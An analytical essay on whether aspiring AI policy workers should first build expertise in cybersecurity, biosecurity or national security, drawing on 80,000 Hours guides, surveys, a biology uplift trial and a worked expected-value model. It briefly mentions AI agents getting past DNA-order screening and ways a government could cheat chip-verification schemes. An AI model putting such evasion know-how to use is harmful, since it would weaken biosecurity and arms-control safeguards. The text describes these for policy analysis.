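# Building expertise in cybersecurity, biosecurity or national security before moving into AI policy

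## What the advice says and where it comes from

AI policy is work on the laws, rules, standards and agreements that govern artificial intelligence. People do it in governments, think tanks, advocacy groups and AI companies. The field is young, and common advice for people who want to enter it is to spend some years first in an older field, either cybersecurity, biosecurity or national security, and earn a speciality and a reputation there. A security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information after a background investigation, would also help. The next step is to move to a government office or a think tank and apply all of this to AI.

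This advice can mean two different things. The first is that people who already have the expertise, such as a network engineer with ten years of experience or a former intelligence analyst, should move into AI policy, which is short of their skills. They still have to learn how AI systems work and what the policy disputes are about, but that takes only months. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want their careers to do a lot of good, has written much of the advice on this subject. Its *AI security* (2026) tells experienced security people to start applying for jobs right away, and suggests a conference, a week-long bootcamp or an introductory course for those who want more background first.

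The other recommendation, building first, is for people without any security background, such as students or web developers, to get one before moving into AI policy. This takes years, most of them in work that has little to do with AI. The alternative, entering now, is to go straight into AI policy and learn on the job.

People who give the advice often slide from recommending that experts in these fields move into AI policy to recommending that newcomers become experts first, but evidence for the first is weak evidence for the second. A veteran of the intelligence agencies may be very useful in AI policy, but it doesn't follow that a 22-year-old should spend her twenties becoming one. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised July 2023) addresses both questions for military service. 80,000 Hours does not recommend joining the military as a way into AI policy, because there are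 many ranks to climb, many people compete for each place, and the early years go entirely to unrelated work. However, it considers existing military experience valuable, particularly for national security jobs, and thinks better of the route for officers of rank O-3 (a captain in the Army) and above.

Both recommendations are meant to build career capital, which is the knowledge, skills, contacts and credentials that make later jobs reachable and later work more effective. *The US AI policy landscape* (80,000 Hours, November 2025) suggests judging how much of it a job would give by asking whom you will meet, what you will learn about how policymaking happens, which skills you will practise and get feedback on, and how strong a credential the job is. A security clearance is itself a credential because it makes the holder more competitive for other jobs that require one. Flexibility also matters,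 and people can lose it by accident, for instance by becoming too closely associated with one political party.

### Who employs people in AI policy

Most of the guides focus on the United States, where the White House is the smallest and most powerful employer. Its roughly 2,000 staff include those of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy across the government, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* (2026) describes the White House as central to the government's response on AI security. Few people begin their careers there, and most arrive after years in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank.

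Most federal jobs are in the departments and agencies. Inside the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced AI chips, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The Defense Department, which an executive order renamed the Department of War in September 2025, tests AI tools for logistics, intelligence analysis and battlefield decisions. Staff at these agencies are mostly civil servants, who stay when a new president takes office. The administration chooses the political appointees above them, who usually leave when it does. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* (2026) rates the appointees' jobs as generally more influential, but notes that they almost always require ties to the party in power.

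Policy staff in Congress work either in a member's personal office or for a committee. Personal office staff cover a broad range of issues, often including AI, while committee staff specialise and do more of the drafting of bills. State governments have also become significant employers in AI policy. In September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks, and the state needs staff to implement it.

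Outside government, think tanks such as RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) produce analysis and brief officials, and advocacy groups lobby for particular measures. Government also contracts out much of its research, including to RAND, and people move between these organisations and government throughout their careers. AI companies have policy teams that deal with regulators and write internal rules. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* (2026) adds a newer type of employer, outside auditors such as METR, which evaluates whether a model has dangerous capabilities before its developer deploys it.

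### What people in the security fields do

Much of cybersecurity work involves looking for ways an attacker could get into a system. Some practitioners do red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to test its defences. Others do threat modelling, which means working out who might attack, how, and which attacks are worth spending money to prevent. Others secure networks and hardware. The field also has a policy side, where few people do hands-on technical work. The requirements in *Cyber Policy and Strategy Planner*, a job description from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, include the ability to develop policy and strategy that comply with existing law, and knowledge of subjects ranging from presidential directives to emerging technologies that someone could exploit.

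Biosecurity covers protection against dangerous outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Johns Hopkins University describes a wide range of jobs in the field, including drafting legislation for a member of Congress, working in maximum-containment laboratories and collecting samples outdoors. It also warns students that biosecurity has no clearly defined career path and suits people who like to change positions every three to five years. 80,000 Hours' *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity* gives simpler examples of the work, such as stockpiling protective equipment or improving the technology that detects pathogens.

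National security is the loosest of these categories. It includes intelligence analysts, diplomats who negotiate arms control, officials who manage defence contracts, and export-control staff who decide which goods may go to which countries. It also includes programme managers at DARPA and IARPA, which fund advanced research for the military and the intelligence services. These managers often oversee research projects worth more than $10 million a year.

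"Five years in security" can mean very different things. A cyber policy planner spends those years learning how government works, while a penetration tester at a private firm may never meet an official and would still need to learn that.

### How the wording has changed

Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford, made an early case for bringing existing experts into AI policy in his *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, written for 80,000 Hours around 2017. He called experts in security and intelligence studies "currently underrepresented" in the field and recommended familiarity with many disciplines plus deep expertise in at least one. For people coming from another area of policy, he suggested online courses, university classes or, for a longer route, a master's degree in AI. His rule of thumb was to read about three AI papers a week, enough to follow a conversation with researchers.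 He mentioned DARPA, IARPA and the National Security Council as places to do AI policy rather than to train for it.

In 2017, Brundage wrote that people without clear credentials in long-term AI issues might sensibly spend "the next few years gaining knowledge and experience", because it would probably be years before putting such policy into practice became critical. His main recommendation to everybody, though, was to "dive in headfirst". His estimate of the timing was reasonable then, but those years have passed, so anyone who repeats the advice to gain experience first needs another reason for it.

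Two years later, Niel Bowerman published *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* (2019), which 80,000 Hours revised in 2023. He mainly meant expertise in AI policy itself, although the title sounds like an argument for building expertise before entering the field. When 80,000 Hours announced the article, it saw room for hundreds of people to prepare in jobs that "may one day allow them" to work on the most important AI policy questions. The revised version gives a rough derivation of that number: if at least 20 senior posts need someone who understands advanced AI, and an entrant has about a 10% chance of reaching a senior post, then about 200 people should start on this path. On this view, a long apprenticeship in a neighbouring post is part of a career in AI policy.

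The revised 80,000 Hours article comes closest to advising people to build expertise elsewhere first when it suggests that one might do graduate study or "work at DoD in non-AI roles" (DoD is the Defense Department) to gain the experience that AI roles demand later. The next sentence partly retracts this, suggesting that as interest in AI has grown, it may be better to "build career capital that does directly touch on AI". The article doesn't mark which text dates from 2019 and which from 2023. Judging by the wording, the Defense Department example is probably original and the qualification was probably added in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject. The revised summary also omits "one day" from the 2019 announcement's phrase "may one day allow them".

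The Defense Department example also fits poorly with the rest of the article, where 80,000 Hours advises against entry-level jobs in the executive branch because promotion from the bottom is so slow. Nor does the article single out the security fields. It lists security studies and cybersecurity among a dozen plausible kinds of expertise, including economics, game theory and chip manufacturing, and doesn't list biosecurity. A condensed career review from the same year, 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, similarly mentions information security and intelligence work as specific skills that might prove valuable.

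### What the guides advise now

In the November 2025 guide, 80,000 Hours warns people early in a policy career against "tunnel vision on AI policy roles" and says that "many" entry-level positions worth considering won't focus on AI. Its February 2026 *Many AI policy careers won’t matter* says that "most" won't, and tells readers to "focus on career capital rather than specialisation".

This is weaker support for building expertise first than it may seem, because the example 80,000 Hours gives is an internship in Congress. The intern spends much of the day answering phones but also makes contacts and gets a feel for the place. That is a policy job outside AI. Several years as a security engineer or laboratory scientist would be nearly the opposite, with a great deal of specialisation and perhaps no contact with policymaking.

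The same guide does have an argument for specialists, based on policy windows, which are short periods when an issue has enough attention for policy to change. When COVID-19 arrived, people who had worked on biosecurity for years became trusted advisers on major decisions almost overnight. The example is real, but those people were experts in the subject of the crisis. By analogy, people with long experience of AI would become the trusted advisers in an AI crisis, and biosecurity specialists would join them mainly if the crisis involved biology.

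The 2026 career reviews are more specific, and they mostly favour people who already have the expertise. In its review of AI security, 80,000 Hours sees an opening for security experts as advisers because those who shape AI policy "often lack deep security expertise", and it considers AI easier to learn than security. It advises beginners to develop expertise quickly in one subfield of AI security or join a research group that already works on it, which is much narrower advice than to work in cybersecurity. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* includes security policy among the related fields that "can build a foundation for later work", and gives biosecurity as an example of useful subject knowledge if it relates to the research the person plans to do.

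The strongest current support for building expertise first is in the review of technical governance, where 80,000 Hours suggests that people who still need career capital "gain deeper expertise in a relevant topic" and names hardware and information security as two good choices. It doesn't specify where to gain that expertise, so a job securing AI systems would fit the suggestion as well as a security job at a bank. The old Defense Department example has lost most of its support. In the 2026 review of US government careers, 80,000 Hours writes that it hasn't recommended many roles in that department, citing the potential for harm, and advises most newcomers against low-level civil service jobs as a first step. It tells them to get credentials that show expertise in AI.

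All of these guides, including Brundage's, come from one publisher, so their agreement should count as a single opinion that has shifted over nine years. The 2019 article based its advice on interviews with people including three senior US officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, and three congressional staffers. Such interviews are a decent guide to what insiders value in a colleague, but they can't show how people who built expertise first fared compared with those who went straight into AI policy.

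80,000 Hours refers readers who want practical detail to Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a free site that the Horizon Institute for Public Service runs. The site has guides to AI, biosecurity and cybersecurity as policy areas, a useful reminder that the last two are careers in their own right. Someone who enters either field to prepare for AI policy may reasonably decide to stay. Advice for other countries puts less emphasis on the security fields. For Britain, Brundage suggested learning how government works from the inside by working for a member of parliament or joining the civil service.

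None of these guides recommends a specific number of years to spend in a security field before moving into policy. 80,000 Hours thinks a strong performer in Congress can go from intern to an influential policy job in two or three years, but that estimate counts only time spent in policy.

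## What each security field brings to AI policy, and what it does not

Someone who has worked in a security field may bring knowledge, a reputation, contacts and a security clearance to AI policy. Some of these lose much of their value when the person changes subject.

Working methods stay useful longest after a move into AI policy. A security engineer who habitually asks how an attacker would get round a defence can ask the same about a rule on AI chips, but her knowledge of one company's firewalls won't help her there. Knowing how an agency drafts a regulation also carries over, because the procedure is much the same for any subject.

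A reputation matters because busy officials often can't check a technical claim themselves and need another way to judge whom to believe. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. One respondent described the policy community as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality".

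But people earn reputations on particular subjects. Officials who trust a virologist on pandemics will probably listen to her on AI and biology, but they have no special reason to listen to her on chips. 80,000 Hours thinks that one substantial, widely read analysis of a specific technical issue can quickly make someone credible, even without a long CV. If so, a person who wants to be known for chip policy may build that reputation sooner by writing about chips than by first becoming known for something else.

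MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They trusted having worked with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague with an established reputation, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Most of them hired for technical research, so the finding is weaker evidence about policy jobs. Still, it suggests that praise from a senior figure in another field may count for little if nobody at the AI organisation knows that person.

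Former colleagues remain useful contacts if they work somewhere that handles AI. A former Commerce Department official may know people who are writing chip rules, while someone who secured a bank's network mostly knows others in bank security. Contacts who are political appointees may leave government after the next election.

A security clearance isn't tied to a subject, so switching to AI doesn't affect it. But it goes inactive when the holder leaves the job that required it, and agencies can usually reactivate it only within about two years. It also helps only with some employers, mainly military and intelligence agencies and their contractors.

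### Cybersecurity and checking an agreement

If two governments agree that neither will train an AI model above a certain size, each needs to know where the other's AI chips are and what they are being used for. One proposal is to build a secret cryptographic key into every chip. The chip would use the key to sign statements about its identity and location, and a registry would check the signatures.

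A security specialist would first work out how a government could cheat. It might extract the key and use it to sign false statements from another device, or move the chip and relay its signals from the old address. 80,000 Hours describes possible defences, including protected areas of the chip that keep the key from being copied and packaging that reveals tampering. A red team would then try to break the system before anyone depended on it. If the team could break every version, the negotiators would need to know that nobody could enforce the limit they were discussing.

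Few people in AI policy or cybersecurity can do this analysis. It requires knowledge of cryptography or hardware security, and an engineer who has spent ten years responding to office phishing attacks would have to learn much of that from scratch. Cryptographers also can't say whether China would accept inspections or the Senate would ratify a treaty.

### Biosecurity and a trial of laboratory novices

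Companies and governments have to decide how tightly to restrict the biology information AI models provide, which depends partly on whether AI helps amateurs do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet.

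The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

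The trial was too small to show that AI doesn't help amateurs, though a congressional staffer might read it that way. Only nine people finished, and Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were also signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

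A statistician could explain all of that, but biosecurity experience helps in judging how the tasks compare with a real attack. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps separately rather than as one continuous project, which made their job easier than an attacker's. The trial also tested only beginners. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's co-authors, treats help for teams of experts designing new weapons as a separate question that is much harder to study.

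An adviser would also have to reconcile the trial with quite different results from computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The AI users were 4.16 times as accurate, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Which result should guide policy depends on whether a real attacker would get stuck in planning or in the lab work, and a biosecurity specialist is the right person to ask.

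Even so, specialists didn't predict the trial well. In a survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted completion rates of 12% with the internet alone and 27% with AI, both far too high. The models in the trial are also well over a year old, so an adviser today would have to judge how much of the result still applies.

### National security and export controls

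In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, using thresholds for computing performance and for the speed at which chips exchange data. According to 80,000 Hours, within months Nvidia had a chip for Chinese customers with the same underlying design but a data speed just low enough to escape the rule. A chip engineer could have warned officials about this workaround, which many national security experts would not have foreseen.

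Export-control specialists and former diplomats are more useful on the problem of remote access to chips. Export controls were designed for goods and technical information that cross borders, but a Chinese company can rent time on chips in another country's data centre without importing anything. An export-control specialist knows whether existing law covers such rentals, what proof of a customer's identity a licensing office can demand, and which allies would have to enforce the same rule for it to work. A former diplomat may have a good idea of how China would retaliate. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this cloud loophole, so the aim was hardly controversial, but it is difficult to write a rule that works.

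Of the three fields, cybersecurity probably has the widest technical use in AI policy, because it applies to AI systems themselves. The same skills help in checking compliance with an agreement and in protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, from theft. Biosecurity knowledge is just as hard to replace but covers only one way AI could do harm. National security experience gives the best contacts and the best understanding of government, but people who have it often depend on others for the technical part.

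### The evidence of demand

80,000 Hours thinks AI is easier to learn than security because most AI security jobs need only conceptual knowledge of AI, which people can teach themselves, while learning to think like an attacker takes time and practice. Some AI safety leaders don't notice when their ideas repeat existing cybersecurity work. The shortage of security expertise is worst in infrastructure security, verification and hardware.

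That is convincing for jobs in AI security, but for AI policy it leaves out a third kind of knowledge, how government works. The people MATS Research interviewed said the main gap among governance candidates was policy context combined with direct government experience. Many technically strong applicants didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch, and the interviewees thought much of this knowledge comes only from working in government. MATS Research did only a few governance interviews, but the point probably applies to most security engineers too.

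Earlier interviews, from around 2023, are broadly consistent with this. A small number of people hiring in AI governance named information security as one of the subjects worth knowing in depth. Some thought junior researchers put too much effort into "context on AI governance", meaning knowledge of which organisation is working on what, which is easy to learn on the job. They did value familiarity with government institutions. Neither set of employers gives much reason to spend a long time studying the AI policy scene before applying for jobs.

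Job advertisements are a useful check on what employers say in interviews. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, each tagged with the main skills it called for. Information security was tagged on 19% of all the postings and 49% of those from AI companies. About two in five of those company jobs also called for software engineering, which suggests that many were for people who would build or protect the company's own systems. Postings from public institutions most often called for policy (55%) or research (48%). Security and policy was not among the eight most common pairs of skills, the least common of which appeared in 104 postings, so at most 104 postings were tagged with both.

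This is a rough measure, because the tags leave out secondary skills and many policy jobs are never posted on a public job board. There was no tag for knowing the AI governance scene, so the postings can't be used to test whether employers overrate that knowledge. But they suggest that employers want security skills mainly for securing AI, and much less often for policy work.

Figures from the wider cybersecurity industry need similar care. Intelligent CISO, a trade magazine, covered a 2026 workforce report in which 30% of organisations adding roles had employed AI governance analysts. Such analysts usually help a company comply with rules and have little say in what the rules are, so the figure is weak evidence of demand for AI policy people.

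### What the national security survey found

The Institute for Security and Technology invited 350 people to take its survey, and 111 completed it between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had served or were still serving in the US government, for a median of ten years, and 93% had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy in some form.

The survey shows that AI policy already has plenty of experienced national security people, including former under secretaries and retired generals. A newcomer with a few years in the field won't stand out among them for that experience alone. But the 93% can't show that national security people have moved into AI policy in large numbers, because the institute recruited through its own professional networks and participants' suggestions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the sample probably has too many people who consider AI an important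 policy issue.

Many respondents complained that the government lacks in-house technical expertise, relies on AI companies to explain their own products and has no independent way to test them. They thought someone who can evaluate a model would be more valuable than another strategist.

Twenty-five survey respondents, most of them specialists in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, answered an optional section that asked whether AI raises the risk of biological weapons. About eight of them (33%) thought it already does so meaningfully, and another 37% expected it to within two to three years. The result has been misreported as 70% thinking AI already raises the risk. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Melissa Hopkins, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave the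 figures at the launch event as 70% already and 33% within two to three years, which add up to more than 100%.

Hopkins also found more agreement about the danger among these respondents than in most of her conversations with people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. This is her impression, and nobody gave the biologists the same questionnaire. If she is right, one possible explanation is that national security people know more about who wants such weapons, partly from classified sources. Another is that they are used to planning for the worst case, while biologists remember how often experiments fail. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true. Some respondents shared the biologists' doubts and argued that designing a pathogen matters less than being able to grow, store and spread it.

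### Where security expertise misleads or runs out

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne discusses experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. They may keep the confidence they earned in their own field without the evidence or skills that justified it, and may not know enough to notice. A cryptographer who is right about how to protect model weights can easily go on to give an opinion on whether AI will cause mass unemployment. The reputation that makes the cryptographer useful in AI policy may also lead a busy official to give both opinions the same weight.

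Ballantyne acknowledges that many questions need evidence from several fields, and most AI policy questions do. Machine learning researchers also trespass when they predict how China will respond to a chip ban. If everyone kept to their own subject, nobody could answer these questions, so the sensible remedy is for experts to work with people from the other fields and say which part of their advice rests on their own expertise.

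Another worry is that people from security fields will see AI mainly as a weapon or as a race with China. The survey gives this some support. Asked for the top three threats from AI to US national security, 72% of respondents included deliberate misuse by adversaries, though people are likely to give that answer when asked about national security. Their policy views were less hawkish than the stereotype. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons and only 10% were opposed. When asked to weigh speed against safety in AI development, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey, and the people who agreed to take part may be more cautious than their colleagues.

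Much of AI policy has little to do with security. Deciding whether an employer may use AI to reject job applicants requires knowledge of discrimination law, and judging whether a few companies control too much of the market is work for competition lawyers and economists. A former intelligence analyst would bring her knowledge of government to such work but not much else, and might have to unlearn some things. When respondents chose which uses of AI should be off limits, 52% chose mass surveillance, the lowest share for any option, compared with 96% for letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons. A civil liberties organisation would probably have ranked surveillance much higher.

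AI is also making some security skills less scarce. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, work that highly paid specialists used to do. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three computer-based biology tasks: programming laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments and getting past the screening that companies apply to DNA orders. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three.

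Expertise is still useful when AI can do the task, because someone has to know what to ask for and be able to judge the answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that, for this reason, people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete novices do. The employers MATS Research interviewed noticed a similar pattern in software, where senior engineers catch bad AI-written code and junior ones often accept it. Policy advice depends mostly on this kind of judgement, so experienced specialists should keep much of their value. Beginners are worse placed because they would normally develop that judgement in entry-level jobs, and the employers expect to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

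## Deciding between building expertise first and entering AI policy now

Building expertise first is worthwhile only if there is still important AI policy work to do afterward. The choice therefore depends partly on how someone expects AI to develop, so two people with the same options may reasonably choose differently.

### How long preparation takes

A master's degree usually takes one or two years and an American doctorate five or six. Neither guarantees that the student learns much about AI. In *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, a software developer describes taking a master's degree on the way into AI policy and finding that nobody in the faculty knew the subject, so the supervisor insisted on finding someone outside to help assess the thesis.

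Even in Congress, probably the quickest place to become senior, it takes a strong performer two or three years. Agencies are slower, including in their hiring, which 80,000 Hours calls "infamously slow".

Official figures for how long security clearances take are easy to misread because they cover different parts of the process. In early 2026, Top Secret investigations averaged 57 days and Secret ones 44, according to the *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026), a progress report from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform. Those averages exclude the slowest tenth of cases and the time spent on adjudication, the stage at which officials decide whether to grant the clearance.

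The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which does more of these investigations than any other agency, now publishes averages for all its cases. ClearanceJobs reports 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. For a Secret clearance, those two stages take 59 and 117 days. Jones reports in *DCSA Processing Times* that the full process across the whole government took an average of 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret in the last quarter of 2025. These government-wide averages again omit the slowest tenth of cases, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR (Legacy Metrics)* (2026).

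It is unclear whether the wait for a clearance will get shorter. The Government Accountability Office found that average times for a first Top Secret clearance rose between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. But *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who wants AI to make the "little tiny decisions" in a check and pass the result to a human.

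For now, a Top Secret clearance is likely to take seven or eight months, and possibly more than a year. An employer has to sponsor the application, so nobody can apply before finding a job that requires a clearance. People who go straight into AI policy face the same wait if their job requires one, so the clearance alone is a poor reason to spend five years in another field first.

### How much time there may be

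Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, described three AI timelines in a May 2026 interview on its podcast. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within a couple of years. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any job people do at a computer, follows between about 2028 and 2030. In a slower version, bottlenecks such as the supply of computing power delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop producing improvements, more computing power becomes too expensive, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

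Todd leaves it to each person to decide how likely these are, but many of the people he talks to expect something fast. Some of those with the best forecasting records told him in February there was about a 10% chance of automated AI research in 2026. Jack Clark of Anthropic puts the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Reed reports that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could arrive within two to three years.

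These forecasts change quickly. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast of how long a software task AI could handle, which already looked too conservative by early March. Anyone who bases a five-year plan on a timeline should expect to revise the timeline several times before finishing.

Automating AI research also wouldn't immediately end all useful policy work. Governments would still have to enforce laws and negotiate agreements, possibly very quickly. Policy could even lengthen the timeline. Rodriguez and Cox describe a plan by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks superintelligence is only a few years away. Under the plan, countries would agree to develop AI more slowly and pause in the mid-2030s. If something like that happened, people now starting a long training would have time to use it, though this would be thanks to people who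 were already working on AI policy.

### The case for each choice

Todd makes the strongest argument for patience. He compares a fresh graduate with someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential position in government, and guesses that the second person can help 10 or even 100 times as much. A student who expects AGI in 2029 may not have graduated by then, so she might do more good by preparing for the early 2030s and accepting the risk of being too late.

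He contrasts this with the view that people should act as though timelines are short. If AGI comes soon, the world will be badly prepared and few people will be working on the problem, so each of them will matter more. He thinks a person's ability to help rises over the years while the value of one extra person falls, so the best time to aim for is somewhere in between. He suggests that young people plan for the medium timeline and established people concentrate on the short one.

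This is a good argument for gaining seniority, but it doesn't show where to gain it. The official in Todd's example has spent ten years in government, and someone who enters AI policy now could spend the same ten years rising there. A detour through security is justified only if it would make a person more useful than the same number of years in AI policy would. We can't work that out from Todd's multiplier, which is a rough guess in any case.

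Ordinary career planning assumes that a field will look much the same after a long training as it did before, and that each year of experience adds to the last. Advocates of entering now argue that these assumptions fail if a few short periods in the next one to four years decide most of what happens with AI. A six-year doctorate before any policy work would then be very hard to defend.

They also think the training can be short. Many questions in AI policy are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and some are narrow enough that a person can read nearly everything about them in a few months. Advocates report seeing people who knew very little become leading experts on such a question within 12 months. But these reports cover only people who succeeded, and nobody has counted those who tried the same thing and failed. Being the best-informed person on one narrow question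 also doesn't give someone the authority of a senior official.

80,000 Hours takes a middle position. Its November 2025 guide makes an exception to its usual advice for people who think the most important decisions will come within three to five years. It says they should probably choose paths that focus on AI earlier while still building career capital. It suggests a staff job in Congress, which often requires only a bachelor's degree and may allow faster promotion. Three to five years from the guide's publication is late 2028 to late 2030, so someone who shares this view and starts five years of preparation today would finish after most or all of the period that matters.

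### Policy windows and the COVID-19 example

A policy window can open and close faster than anyone can train for it. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, a month and a half after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Anyone who wanted to influence that law had to have knowledge and contacts beforehand. Other issues move slowly enough for a newcomer to catch up. For example, Congress took years to restrict cigarette advertising after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer.

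Both sides use COVID-19 as an example. 80,000 Hours cites the sudden influence of biosecurity specialists, but advocates of entering now reply that the people who mattered most in March 2020 weren't necessarily the most credentialed epidemiologists. They accept that some had spent years writing pandemic plans, but say others had no special preparation and were just in the right place and quick to react.

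Both claims may well be true, since a crisis that large needed many people. But neither side names the people it has in mind or says how many there were, so we can't tell from the example whether preparation or position mattered more.

Even the unprepared people in this account were well positioned, which usually means having a job near the decisions before the crisis starts. This is a reason to enter government early, whatever subject someone works on. A security job at the White House or the Commerce Department could put someone in a good position for an AI crisis, but a security job at a bank probably wouldn't.

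### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and meant to be replaced with the reader's own. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI policy work stops making a difference after 3 years, a 40% chance that it stops after 7, and a 30% chance that it stops after 20.

Someone who enters now spends one year learning and looking for a job, then does one unit of useful work a year. That leaves 2, 6 or 19 years of work, so the expected total is:

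0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 19 = 8.7 units

Someone who builds first spends five years doing so. She then moves into AI policy with probability q and does m units of useful work a year. If influence ends after three years she has missed it, and otherwise she has 2 or 15 years left. Her expected total is:

(0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 15) × q × m = 5.3qm units

The two choices are equally good when 5.3qm = 8.7, or qm ≈ 1.64. If 60% of people who build expertise first later move into AI policy (q = 0.6), m has to be about 2.7, meaning the preparation must make them about 2.7 times as useful each year as people who went straight in.

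Most of the value of building expertise first comes from the slowest scenario, which supplies 4.5 of the 5.3, so shorter timelines greatly reduce that value. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, from the fastest scenario to the slowest, entering now is worth 4.9 units and building first is worth 2.1qm, and m has to be 3.9 for the two to be equal.

Ten years of preparation, like the rise in Todd's example, would finish in time only in the slowest scenario. It would need an m of 4.8 with the original probabilities and 8.2 with the shorter timelines. Todd's lower figure of 10 would be high enough in both cases, but only if the people who entered now were still working at a beginner's level ten years later.

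### Changing the assumptions

The example leaves out several important factors, some favoring each choice. The table shows the value of m at which the choices are equally good after one change at a time. All rows use q = 0.6, and all but the second use the original probabilities.

| Change to the example | Break-even m |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.7 |
| Shorter timelines | 3.9 |
| Preparation takes two years instead of five | 1.9 |
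| Those who enter now double their yearly output after five years of AI policy work | 4.2 |
| Everybody doubles their output after five years of AI policy work | 2.7 |
| Work done in the next five years counts double | 3.8 |
| Security work is worth half a unit a year | 1.7 |
| Those who enter now also have only a 60% chance of getting in | 1.6 |
| The same, but those who fail then build expertise | 2.5 |

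People who enter now also get promoted, which can make the bar for building expertise first much higher. But if people who build expertise first improve at the same rate once they enter, the bar returns to its original level. The right bar is probably somewhere in between, because a former security official may enter AI policy at a middle or senior level. In that case, m already includes much of her seniority, and she has less room to rise.

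Early work may count for more because the field is small. People who join now can help train those who come later, and some work, such as negotiating an international agreement, has to happen in stages that can't all be done at once at the end, even with extra staff. But early work may not be worth twice as much as later work, because people who work closer to the arrival of very powerful AI will know better what it looks like, and a growing field needs experienced people to direct its juniors.

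Security work also does some good of its own. Todd says that protection against pandemics would be worth having anyway, and that faster technological progress could make the danger worse. If security work is half as valuable per year as a beginner's AI policy work, and people who never move keep doing it, the requirement falls to 1.7, as shown in the row for security work. It would fall less for a job that does little for anyone outside the company.

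The original example favors entering now by assuming that everyone who tries to enter AI policy succeeds. Todd warns that many of these jobs are very competitive. If both groups have a 60% chance of getting in, people who build first need to be only 1.6 times as useful. But someone who fails to get in usually finds out within a year and can start building then. In the example, that year's delay reduces the value of building by about 13%, from 5.3qm to 4.6qm, so trying to enter first loses little.

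Todd suggests that people who get no offers spend the next one or two years learning a useful skill, in government, a start-up or another field. That is much shorter than the five years in the example, and the table shows that a two-year preparation has to make someone only 1.9 times as useful.

Someone who starts by building expertise can still move into AI policy sooner than planned. Leaving a doctorate is easier than getting into one, so a student can quit if she becomes convinced that timelines are short. But if she waits until companies have visibly automated AI research, the decisions she hoped to influence may already have been made.

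Nobody has measured m or q for people who moved from security into AI policy, so the calculation can't determine which choice is right. It does help show what someone has to believe to justify each one. A student who thinks five years in cybersecurity would make her 50% more useful than going straight in should enter now under nearly all of these assumptions. One who expects a fivefold gain has a case for waiting, if she is also likely to move into policy afterwards.

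### People who already work in a security field

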